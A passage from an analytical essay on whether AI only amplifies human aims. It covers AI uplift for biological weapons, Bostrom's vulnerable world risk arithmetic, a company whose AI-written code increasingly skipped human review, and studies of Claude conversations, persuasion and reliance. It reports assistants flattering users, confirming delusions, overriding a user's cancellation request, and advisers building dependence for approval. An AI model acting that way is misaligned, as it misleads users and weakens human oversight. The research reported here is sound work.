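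The evidence against Toyama is clearer for tasks done on a computer. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares the laboratory trial with another study from the same month, in which novices with AI answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without it. Scale Labs, a partner in that study, reports that the AI-assisted novices beat trained experts on several of the tests. So for written answers, AI substituted for missing ability, which Toyama says technology can't do. His law holds up better in the laboratory, where a person has to recognise a bad answer and act on a good one.

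The most relevant evidence about experts comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, published in June. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with extra filters and restricts Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, to vetted partners. It treats the model as able to give significant help with known biological or chemical weapons to people with a basic technical education. It concluded that the model could not yet replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon, but called this a much less clear judgement than before. It also thought the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

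In a crop-protection exercise reported by Anthropic, six biologists with doctorates were each paired with someone skilled at using AI. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

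With only six teams, though, a random ranking would have put generalists in the top two places one time in five. No team worked without AI, so the time saved is the graders' guess. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR, who examined Anthropic's judgement on the later Mythos 5.1, note that the company now focuses on whether a model can replace or speed up experts, because it already assumes that its models can help people with basic training.

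The crop exercise suggests that AI can narrow the gap between a generalist and a specialist, which Toyama's law wouldn't predict. But the generalists had doctorates and years of practice. In Anthropic's tests on chemical weapons, users with more expertise got more out of the model. The testers also saw the model propose overoptimistic plans and sometimes continue with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. People who can catch such mistakes gain much more than people who can't, so trained people probably still have the advantage in practical biology.

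### When one person's choice is enough

Beginners far outnumber experts, so a small gain for beginners could matter more than a large gain for experts. How much it matters depends on how many people could do serious harm and how likely each of them is to try.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning useful, or grey, meaning both useful and harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that most people would never have used one, but a few would have, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and would have destroyed many cities.

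Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have a wide range of motives. A small group, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal by doing so. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

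Bostrom worries about biology because one release could spread. If a group of five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear device with a year's work, most cities would probably survive. But if such a group could make an agent that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

A short calculation shows why. Let N be the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, and p the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. Each refrains with probability 1 − p. If their choices are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

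1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.0001, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5 per cent for 1,000 people and 63 per cent for 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. As long as the total risk is small, it is close to N × p, so doubling the number of capable people roughly doubles it. With 10,000 such people, the average is one catastrophe a year, and 9,999 of them can behave well and still suffer the consequences of what one person does.

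Independence is a strong assumption. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, describes the apocalyptic residual as a changing group whose members may share causes, and suggests totalitarianism as an important one. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so this is a proposal more than a finding, but shared causes would change the result. Suppose p is zero in nine years out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth, when some ideology is spreading. The average is still 0.0001. With 10,000 capable people, a catastrophe is almost certain in the bad year and impossible in the others, so the average yearly chance is about 10 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent that independence gives. For a given average p, assuming independence therefore overstates how often at least one catastrophe happens. It also understates how bad the bad years are, since in this example about ten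 people would act in the same year.

However, Bostrom expects the first attack to make the idea familiar to everyone, which would raise p through imitation. The formula also assumes that each person can act alone. If the work takes five people, 10,000 capable people can form at most 2,000 separate teams. With the same p for each team, the yearly chance of an attack falls to about 18 per cent.

### Materials, skill and public defences

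The usual reply to Bostrom is that an attacker still has to obtain materials, acquire practical skill and get past public defences, and that information from an AI model doesn't remove these obstacles. Predictions that biology will become easy are also fairly old. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), which disputes the idea that amateurs will give bioterrorists what they need, quotes a 2003 forecast that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". In Anthropic's own exercise on catastrophic biological scenarios, none of the five teams produced a written plan without critical gaps.

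The trial gives mixed support to the argument from practical skill. About 94 per cent of the volunteers failed to complete the core tasks, although they had a good laboratory and free materials. Growing cells had looked difficult before the trial because people usually learn it by watching an experienced colleague, but more than half of the volunteers learned it without one. Five people also completed all three core tasks without AI, so it would be rash to assume that the need for practical skill stops every beginner.

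Materials are a more promising place to intervene, because an attacker has to get them from someone. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a machine for it. This arrangement would work even if the customer had an AI model with no safeguards. It would also supplement AI companies' access limits, which can fail. Anthropic admits that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the model.

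Public defences could reduce p for everyone, since early detection and vaccines could contain an otherwise catastrophic outbreak, whoever started it. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability can close once affordable protection exists. Forecasters also seem to expect the remaining obstacles to prevent much of any gain in skill from raising the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is informed opinion, and these forecasters had overestimated how well the volunteers in the first trial would do.

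Bostrom's more general remedy is much harder to accept. He argues that full protection against black balls of this kind would need constant surveillance of everyone in the world. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. A government could also use this surveillance to watch its critics. If Ćirković is right that oppression creates some of the people who want to destroy everything, surveillance might even add to their number. Licences for risky work and checks on DNA orders would protect against fewer threats, but they would not restrict most people's freedom.

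### The four questions

The researchers set the aim in the trial, as an attacker would in an attack. AI models recommended some of the methods and materials, and beginners often couldn't tell which recommendations were wrong. An AI company, a supplier or the police could stop an attacker during the months of preparation, but no company could refuse requests to a model the attacker had downloaded. Once a contagious agent was spreading, nobody could undo its release. People who had no part in the choice would fall ill, and even a good vaccine would come too late to save some of them.

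## A company that asked its programmers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its research and development staff, asking them to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. Nobody wanted to do harm. The managers announced their aim, chose a number to measure it by and kept detailed records. If the people who choose what to do keep control of the outcome, these managers should have kept it.

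The company measured output by the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code. Other programmers can inspect it and ask for corrections before someone merges it into the main version. At this company, merged changes go live automatically.

### Output doubled

The company opened its records to outside researchers and took no part in the analysis. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the first four months of 2025, before the email, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. On the managers' measure, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers' idle months, output rose by a factor of 2.31.

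This comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI. The developers who took up AI early were already more productive than the rest, and other things at the company changed over the same months. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool. The sample was 564 developers with at least three active months, including 113 who never used the tools, according to usage logs. The output of these 113 showed roughly what would have happened without AI. Because people started in different months, the researchers could partly separate the effect of AI from events that affected everyone at once.

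Output clearly doubled, but it is much less clear how much of the increase AI caused. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had multiplied a given developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. Most of this gain built up as people used the tools more, and a smaller part came as soon as they started. But people who are busy for other reasons also use AI more, so the researchers treat the link between accumulated use and output as an association. Two stricter methods of estimating the average effect of starting to use AI gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

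He and colleagues think most companies should expect less than this one achieved. It was young and keen on AI, and it paid for the tools without a spending limit. Spending on Claude Code, its main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Even here, the gain was 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022, but only 12 per cent in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from no gain. A bank with thirty-year-old software would probably see less. The result is an upper limit only for the tools of that period, and later models may do better.

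### Fewer people read the code

By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much work.

Suppose a company's reviewers have 50 hours a week and 100 changes arrive, so each change gets 30 minutes. If 200 changes arrive and the reviewers still have 50 hours, they can spend 15 minutes on each change. Or they can spend 30 minutes on half of them and either leave the rest unread or let another AI read them.

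To compare these options using invented numbers, suppose that 2 in every 100 changes contain a serious flaw. Suppose also that a person catches 60 per cent of these flaws when spending 30 minutes on each change and 40 per cent when spending 15, and that the AI reviewer catches 60 per cent.

| Weekly arrangement | Serious flaws | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, 30 minutes each | 2 | 0.8 |
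| 200 changes, 15 minutes each | 4 | 2.4 |
| 200 changes, people read half for 30 minutes each | 4 | 2.8 |
| 200 changes, people read half and AI reads half | 4 | 1.6 |

If reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change, they can still refuse any of them, but they understand less of what they approve, and with enough changes they end up approving code they haven't really checked. If they leave half the changes unread, they keep their old control over the half they read and have none over the rest until something breaks. They can limit the damage by reading the riskiest changes, provided they can recognise them.

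Letting AI read the other half is *delegation*, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system while keeping formal responsibility for it. This option looks best in the table because the company misses no more flaws per change than before, but that result depends on the AI reviewer catching flaws as well as a person does. It may catch fewer if it tends to overlook the same mistakes that the AI writer makes. Review also teaches programmers what their colleagues' code does, so if only software has read a change, the person who has to repair it a year later must first work out what it does.

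In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) connect this problem to the *span of control*, an old management term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, it is the number of agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. They expect this number to depend on the task, with closer checking where mistakes are serious and lighter checking for routine work.

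The company in the study used all three options to some degree. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Late in the period, the company began letting AI approve some changes by itself.

People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests than before, but the number they reviewed more than doubled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and commented on 39. They reviewed roughly 211 of the 310 and commented on about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

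Much of the extra human review produced no written comments. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and about half of all pull requests already received one before the mandate. The records don't show how long anyone spent reading. Changes that received written comments remained slow. Before AI use took off, one in ten of these took longer than about 63 hours from first draft to merging. That figure rose to 114 hours at its worst and was still about 73 in 2026. The company cleared its backlog mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

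The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed about the same, and so did the share it later reverted, or undid. When He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same person in the same month, they found that the company reverted the AI-written ones slightly less often. They take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. But programmers usually revert a change because someone has noticed a problem with it, so the revert rate would not reflect security holes that nobody has found or code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years.

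### More pull requests and more software

A measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target, which is known as *Goodhart's law*. Programmers could have doubled their pull requests by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. When He and colleagues looked for signs of this, they found that pull requests had grown. The median went from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. But AI may write more code to do the same job, so longer changes don't prove that more work got done.

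Using pull request titles as a rough guide to their contents, the researchers estimate that AI, at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026, had multiplied new features by 2.1 and bug fixes by 2.6. The increase in fixes is good news if the bugs already existed, but not if AI had introduced them. Developers followed AI-written changes with a fix more often than they did other changes, but they also followed them with a new feature more often, by almost the same margin. This suggests that they were busier in general, and gives no clear sign that they were fixing the AI's mistakes. The researchers had no records of releases or customers' use, so they couldn't tell whether anyone outside the company benefited.

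*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study that followed the work further towards users. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many used AI without leaving any public sign of it.

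With all the AI tools combined, developers saved 180 per cent more *commits*, which are bundles of related code changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but put out only 30 per cent more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. The releases figure excludes the most autonomous agents because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140 per cent.

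Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before with human work, such as reviewing or planning a release. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this work. If the code reaching a stage rises by a factor A while human work stays the same, their estimate implies that the output of that stage rises by a factor of

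(θA⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3),

where θ is the percentage by which output rises when the incoming code rises by 1 per cent. Take θ = 0.5 as an illustration. Twice as much code then gives 21 per cent more output at the next stage, and only 9 per cent more after another stage like it. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise output at the next stage by no more than 26 per cent. People can move their effort to the bottleneck, which this calculation ignores, so a company that reorganises around review could do better.

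Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data aren't enough to tell whether these apps were poor or users need more time to find them.

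The company with the mandate sells software to other businesses. Demirer and colleagues did not study that kind of software, so their 30 per cent may not apply to it. But their results make it unlikely that twice as many pull requests gave the company's customers twice as much useful software. The same caution applies inside AI laboratories. Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code at Anthropic doesn't mean eight times as much research. The managers who set the mandate got more pull requests, which is what they measured, and the checks for gaming suggest that they also got more real work. We don't know whether they got the doubled productivity they asked for, and I see no way to tell from pull requests alone.

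### What Google's survey found about amplification

The difference between new and old code at this company fits a broader finding from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys technology workers about how their teams build software. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025 and more than 100 hours of qualitative material. Its main conclusion is that AI amplifies the strengths of organisations that work well and the dysfunctions of those that struggle.

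In one of its examples, Adidas teams that could change their software independently and test it quickly reported productivity gains of 20 to 30 per cent from AI. Teams whose work was tied to the company's central planning system saw little or no benefit. Across the survey, more use of AI was associated with faster delivery but also with more *instability*, meaning releases that fail or need urgent repair. He and colleagues found a flat revert rate, which is more reassuring, but both findings could be right because a team can repair a failed release without reverting anything.

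The survey is weaker evidence than company records because several of its measures are self-assessments, and it is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether AI made good teams better or good teams were quicker to use it well. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, also told TechTarget that the effect was "not a huge improvement". Google sells AI tools, and the sponsors included companies with an interest in the subject, such as Jellyfish, an engineering-software vendor that mentions its sponsorship in *AI as Amplifier* (2025).

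DORA's conclusion closely resembles Toyama's law, but supports only the part of the law about ability. An organisation with good tests and clear responsibilities gets more from AI, as Toyama would expect. The survey doesn't establish whether the organisation's aims stay the same as it does so. In the foreword, the software researcher Gene Kim compares AI-assisted programming to driving at 50 miles an hour after a lifetime of walking, and concludes that "our control systems—that's us—must also speed up". People at the company with the mandate did speed up, but not as much as the flow of code.

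### Programmers misjudged their own speed

Another problem with surveys like DORA's is that programmers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved*, gives the confidence interval for the slowdown as 2 to 39 per cent.

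That trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, developers who had taken part before finished tasks an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent faster. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown. Bowley (2026) warns in *METR’s developer productivity research* against reading the result as proof of an 18 per cent gain. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. In its February update, METR (2026) said that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

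People's estimates of how much AI helps them have meanwhile risen. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

A programmer who can't tell whether a tool is slowing her down will have trouble deciding when to use it. Her managers may be able to correct her if they keep good records, which is a reason to measure output, even imperfectly.

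### How much control the managers kept

The managers in this case had several kinds of control that people often lack. They set the target themselves, with a date and a measure. They could see who used AI, how much it cost and what happened to every pull request. They could stop paying for a tool, and in February 2026 the company retired Cursor, one of its two main ones, although Claude Code had largely replaced it by then. If a change caused trouble, programmers could restore the earlier version. The company itself moved review to AI, and a company is entitled to decide that people should read less code. On this view, as the amplification thesis predicts, AI helped an organisation do much more of what its managers wanted, and they kept the power to change their minds.

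Most of this seems right, but the weakest part is the claim that managers chose the change in review. He and colleagues describe it as a reaction to the growing volume of code, and there is no evidence in the public account that anyone decided in June 2025 that a third of changes should skip human review. The managers chose to double output, and the new way of checking code followed from that choice. They could still have slowed down or hired more reviewers, so this is a milder case than the Skolt herders' snowmobiles, but in both cases choosing speed also changed how people worked.

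The company would also find it hard to withdraw AI. Reverting one change is easy, but by April 2026 the company had months of code that depended on other AI-written code, some of which no person had reviewed. Its programmers would have to go back to working by hand, and METR's trouble in finding volunteers suggests that many would object. The managers could probably still withdraw AI, but doing so would become harder with every month of unreviewed code.

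### The four questions

The managers set the aim and chose the measure, and the programmers pursued the aim with AI tools that drafted most of the changes. Programmers and reviewers then had to accept, correct or reject those drafts. People could stop any change they read in time, but by the end about a third had no human review, and merged changes went live automatically. The company seems to have found the overall result acceptable, though nobody has shown what its customers gained or what the code will cost to maintain. It can easily reverse single changes, but returning to the old way of working would be slow and expensive.

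## People who ask an AI assistant what to do

Many people turn to an AI assistant before they know what they want, unlike the managers who had decided they wanted twice as much software before their programmers opened an AI tool. They ask whether to leave a partner, what a friend meant by a curt message, or whether they behaved badly at a family dinner. According to the amplification thesis, people still choose their own aims, which is harder to defend here than in espionage or programming. If an assistant's answer changes what someone believes or wants, they may act freely and efficiently on an aim they would not otherwise have had.

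In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer site, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. This definition doesn't consider how much money or freedom she has, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on what matters to him is not disempowered in this sense.

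They illustrate the three distortions with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Her beliefs are distorted if an assistant convinces her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Her value judgement is distorted if she knows the facts but gives in to pressure from the assistant to rank economic need above nature. Her action is distorted if she knows the facts and cares about the forest but, because she is short of time, sends the authorities a comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express her view.

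Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. Researchers can rarely identify these values from a transcript. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument about jobs may type the same words as someone who has been worn down. The researchers therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but the patient is not disempowered if the doctor does what the patient considers best. *Actual* disempowerment requires some sign that the distortion happened, such as a user returning to say that she regrets sending a message.

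### How an AI sorted the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical work. It also removed conversations where the user wanted to do harm, because the researchers don't think a model should empower such users.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three distortions. On beliefs, for example, a conversation was rated mild if the assistant let a wrong statistic pass, and severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion about a government plot. The model also checked conversations rated moderate or severe for signs of actual disempowerment. AI models summarised these conversations and a program grouped similar summaries, so the researchers could study common patterns without reading anyone's private messages.

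The table combines the rates in the paper with those in Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each distortion. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 per cent on health and under 1 per cent on software. Software accounted for about 40 per cent of all use, so the overall average is a poor guide to the rate for someone who mainly asks about her marriage. At 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider conservative for a popular chatbot, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000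 conversations.

In the severe cases involving beliefs, Claude often agreed emphatically with people who thought relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Flattering agreement was the most common cause of potential distortion, and outright fabrication was rare. On value judgements, Claude called partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told people to leave them. On actions, it wrote complete romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

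The users had asked for all this. They wrote "am I wrong?" or "give me the script", and seldom objected to the reply. Anthropic concludes that people were handing over their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. The amplification thesis fairly describes many of these conversations, in which the assistant only enlarged a suspicion or a wish that the person already had. But a man who asks whether his colleagues are plotting against him presumably also wants to know the truth. If the assistant reinforces his suspicion, it defeats that aim, and he has no way of noticing.

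### Why the ratings were good

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three distortions, probably because people got what they had asked for and rated it before they saw the consequences. When a conversation contained signs that someone's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, the share was well below average, which isn't surprising because the signs were often expressions of regret. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average, since they didn't know that anything was wrong.

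AI companies use people's ratings in training. A common method is to train a *preference model*, which predicts which of several answers people would like best, and then train the assistant to give answers that score well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people receive a finished message to send to an angry sister, and another 100 receive questions that help them work out what they want to say. In the first group, 85 approve at once and 40 regret the message a month later. In the second, 70 approve at once and 10 have regrets a month later. Because the preference model is trained on the immediate ratings, which are collected before the regrets appear, training favours the finished message.

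Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of Anthropic's had this bias. They made up 360 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples of these. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, more of the selected replies would have been disempowering as the samples grew. The share of disempowering replies barely changed. So this preference model pushed the assistant neither towards taking over people's decisions, as the raw ratings might have suggested, nor away from it. But the AI that judged the replies was inconsistent, so a small effect is hard to rule out.

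### How much weight the rates can bear

The ratings came from an AI, Opus 4.5, which was within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time in a check against human raters. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a "severe" that should have been "moderate" counts as agreement. Small error rates also matter more when severe cases are rare. A rate of 0.076 per cent corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the model had wrongly marked 1 in 3,000 conversations as severe, about 500 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The screening step erred in the other direction, missing a little over 10 per cent of the relevant conversations. The rater was also a Claude model judging other Claude models, and may have treated their style of flattery as normal.

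The data included only one transcript for most users. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because a woman who sends a scripted message and regrets it has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. That seems right for actions, but the figures for beliefs could be too low or too high. An AI that reads one side of a story can't tell whether a husband is manipulative or a neighbour is a stalker, so some of the "distorted" beliefs may have been true.

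Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the company has an interest in its product looking safe. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had earlier co-written the paper that proposed the idea of gradual disempowerment, so they had a reason to look for evidence of it. The larger problem is that the study has no comparison group. A friend may also say "he's toxic, leave him", and nobody knows whether the people in these conversations would have got better advice elsewhere.

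The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not establish the cause. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but the rise went on for months, which a single release can't fully explain. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with a chatbot. Or only the sample may have changed, because as models improve, fewer people use the thumbs-down button to report simple failures, and other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings.

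### Experiments that changed people's minds

Experiments with comparison groups can show that an AI caused a change, though under more artificial conditions. Sharma and colleagues cite two that bear on ordinary use. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a language model that favoured one opinion, and the opinions in their texts shifted. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, adds that the writers' own attitudes also shifted afterwards. If only the texts had shifted, that would be a distortion of action, since the words would not quite express what the writer thinks. If the writer then comes to agree with the words, the tool has changed her view while she believed it was helping her express it. In the other experiment, from 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering AI became less willing to make peace.

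The most thorough evidence concerns AI that someone has told to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics, were paid for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved people by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal and talked to an AI arguing for it, 48 per cent ended up supporting it.

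The AI seems to have won because it said more. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims they made predicted how much they persuaded people, and whether the claims were true made little difference. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to people's sense that the other side had made things up.

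The conversations changed what people wanted and did, as well as their opinions. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But most of the effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on giving was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

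These experiments show that AI can change what people think and what they give money to, so it is hard to maintain that AI leaves people's aims unchanged. They don't show that a person who asks Claude about her landlord will come away with new political views, because the participants were in paid studies, talked with the AI for about 14 minutes at a time, and the AI had been instructed to persuade them. A campaign or a charity would have to write that instruction, and a defender of the amplification thesis can say that AI amplifies its aims. But, as with the soap operas, a defender who says this can no longer say that the audience is in control. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that if everyone has access to the same persuasive AI, the companies that supply it gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for.

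An assistant can also act against a person's wishes without changing them. Yang studied assistants that remember earlier conversations and use them to overrule a new instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some assistants openly resisted the instruction, and their users were less likely to finish the task. Others wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead of the cancellation the user had requested. Seventy-five per cent of their users sent the letter, including 11 whose final stated wish was to cancel. Many of the others may have come to prefer a suspension, so we can't assume that the assistant went against their wishes. But for those 11, the assistant completed a task and they approved the result, even though it wasn't what they wanted.

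### Letting an agent choose

Some people let an AI agent choose for them instead of asking it for advice. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examines how such choices differ from people's own. Its first part uses data on 1,000 Americans from a Facebook app that ran between 2007 and 2012. The 110,000 choices are pages that these people had decided to follow, such as Lady Gaga or *The New York Times*. The researchers repeatedly showed the model GPT-4o two pages that a person already followed and asked which one to recommend. A generic agent received no information about the person, and a personalised one received a profile that a model had written from the person's posts.

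Both agents favoured popular pages and narrowed the range of topics. The generic agent favoured popular pages more strongly, while the personalised agent narrowed the range more. The researchers measured range by how evenly the choices were spread over categories. If someone's pages are half music and half sport, the score is 1, the maximum. If an agent picks nine music pages for every sports page, the score falls to about 0.47.

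The effects were mostly small, the largest being about a third of a standard deviation. They were measured against a random pick from each pair, which stood in for human decisions. Almost anyone with preferences, including the user herself, would choose more narrowly than that.

The second part of the study fixed this. In it, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and agents picked the same number for them. The results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. The generic agent chose items that were much more popular than people's own picks, but also more varied. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did and covered as many topics, though the items on its lists were more alike. With most versions of the personalised agent, people with unusual taste were no more likely than others to get unusual recommendations.

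When people made the final choice themselves, the assistant had much less effect. Matz and colleagues showed some participants the 150 items in an order chosen by ChatGPT and others the items in random order, and found almost no difference in how popular or varied their picks were. This is reassuring about agenda control in this one setting, where everyone could still see the whole list, but an assistant that offers three restaurants leaves out the rest. The study also compares lists made at one time, so it can't show whether a person's taste changes after a year of letting an agent choose.

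### When advice builds reliance

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when an AI adviser would gain from getting people to follow it more and more. The question comes from an old AI safety proposal to let a powerful AI only answer questions, which seems safe because people can ignore the answers. Oberman replies that people can ignore any single answer, but may stop doing so over a long relationship. No experiment has yet tracked whether this happens over the years.

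In the model, a person follows the advice in a given round with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance ε then changes according to

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.01 and no fading, a person who starts at zero follows 1 per cent of the advice after one such message and about 47 per cent after 64 of them.

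The adviser's reward is the user's approval. A plain, helpful answer gets the most approval for its content. A message that builds reliance, perhaps by flattering the user, is slightly less useful and gets slightly less approval for its content. But people who rely on an adviser question it less and approve of it more, so each increase in reliance raises approval in every later round.

In Oberman's example the cost is 0.1 units of approval, each message raises reliance by up to 0.01, and each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round. The adviser values approval 5 per cent less for each round it has to wait. Suppose that the system wipes its memory after 15 rounds and reliance goes back to zero. A flattering message in the first round then has 14 later rounds in which to pay off, and the return is

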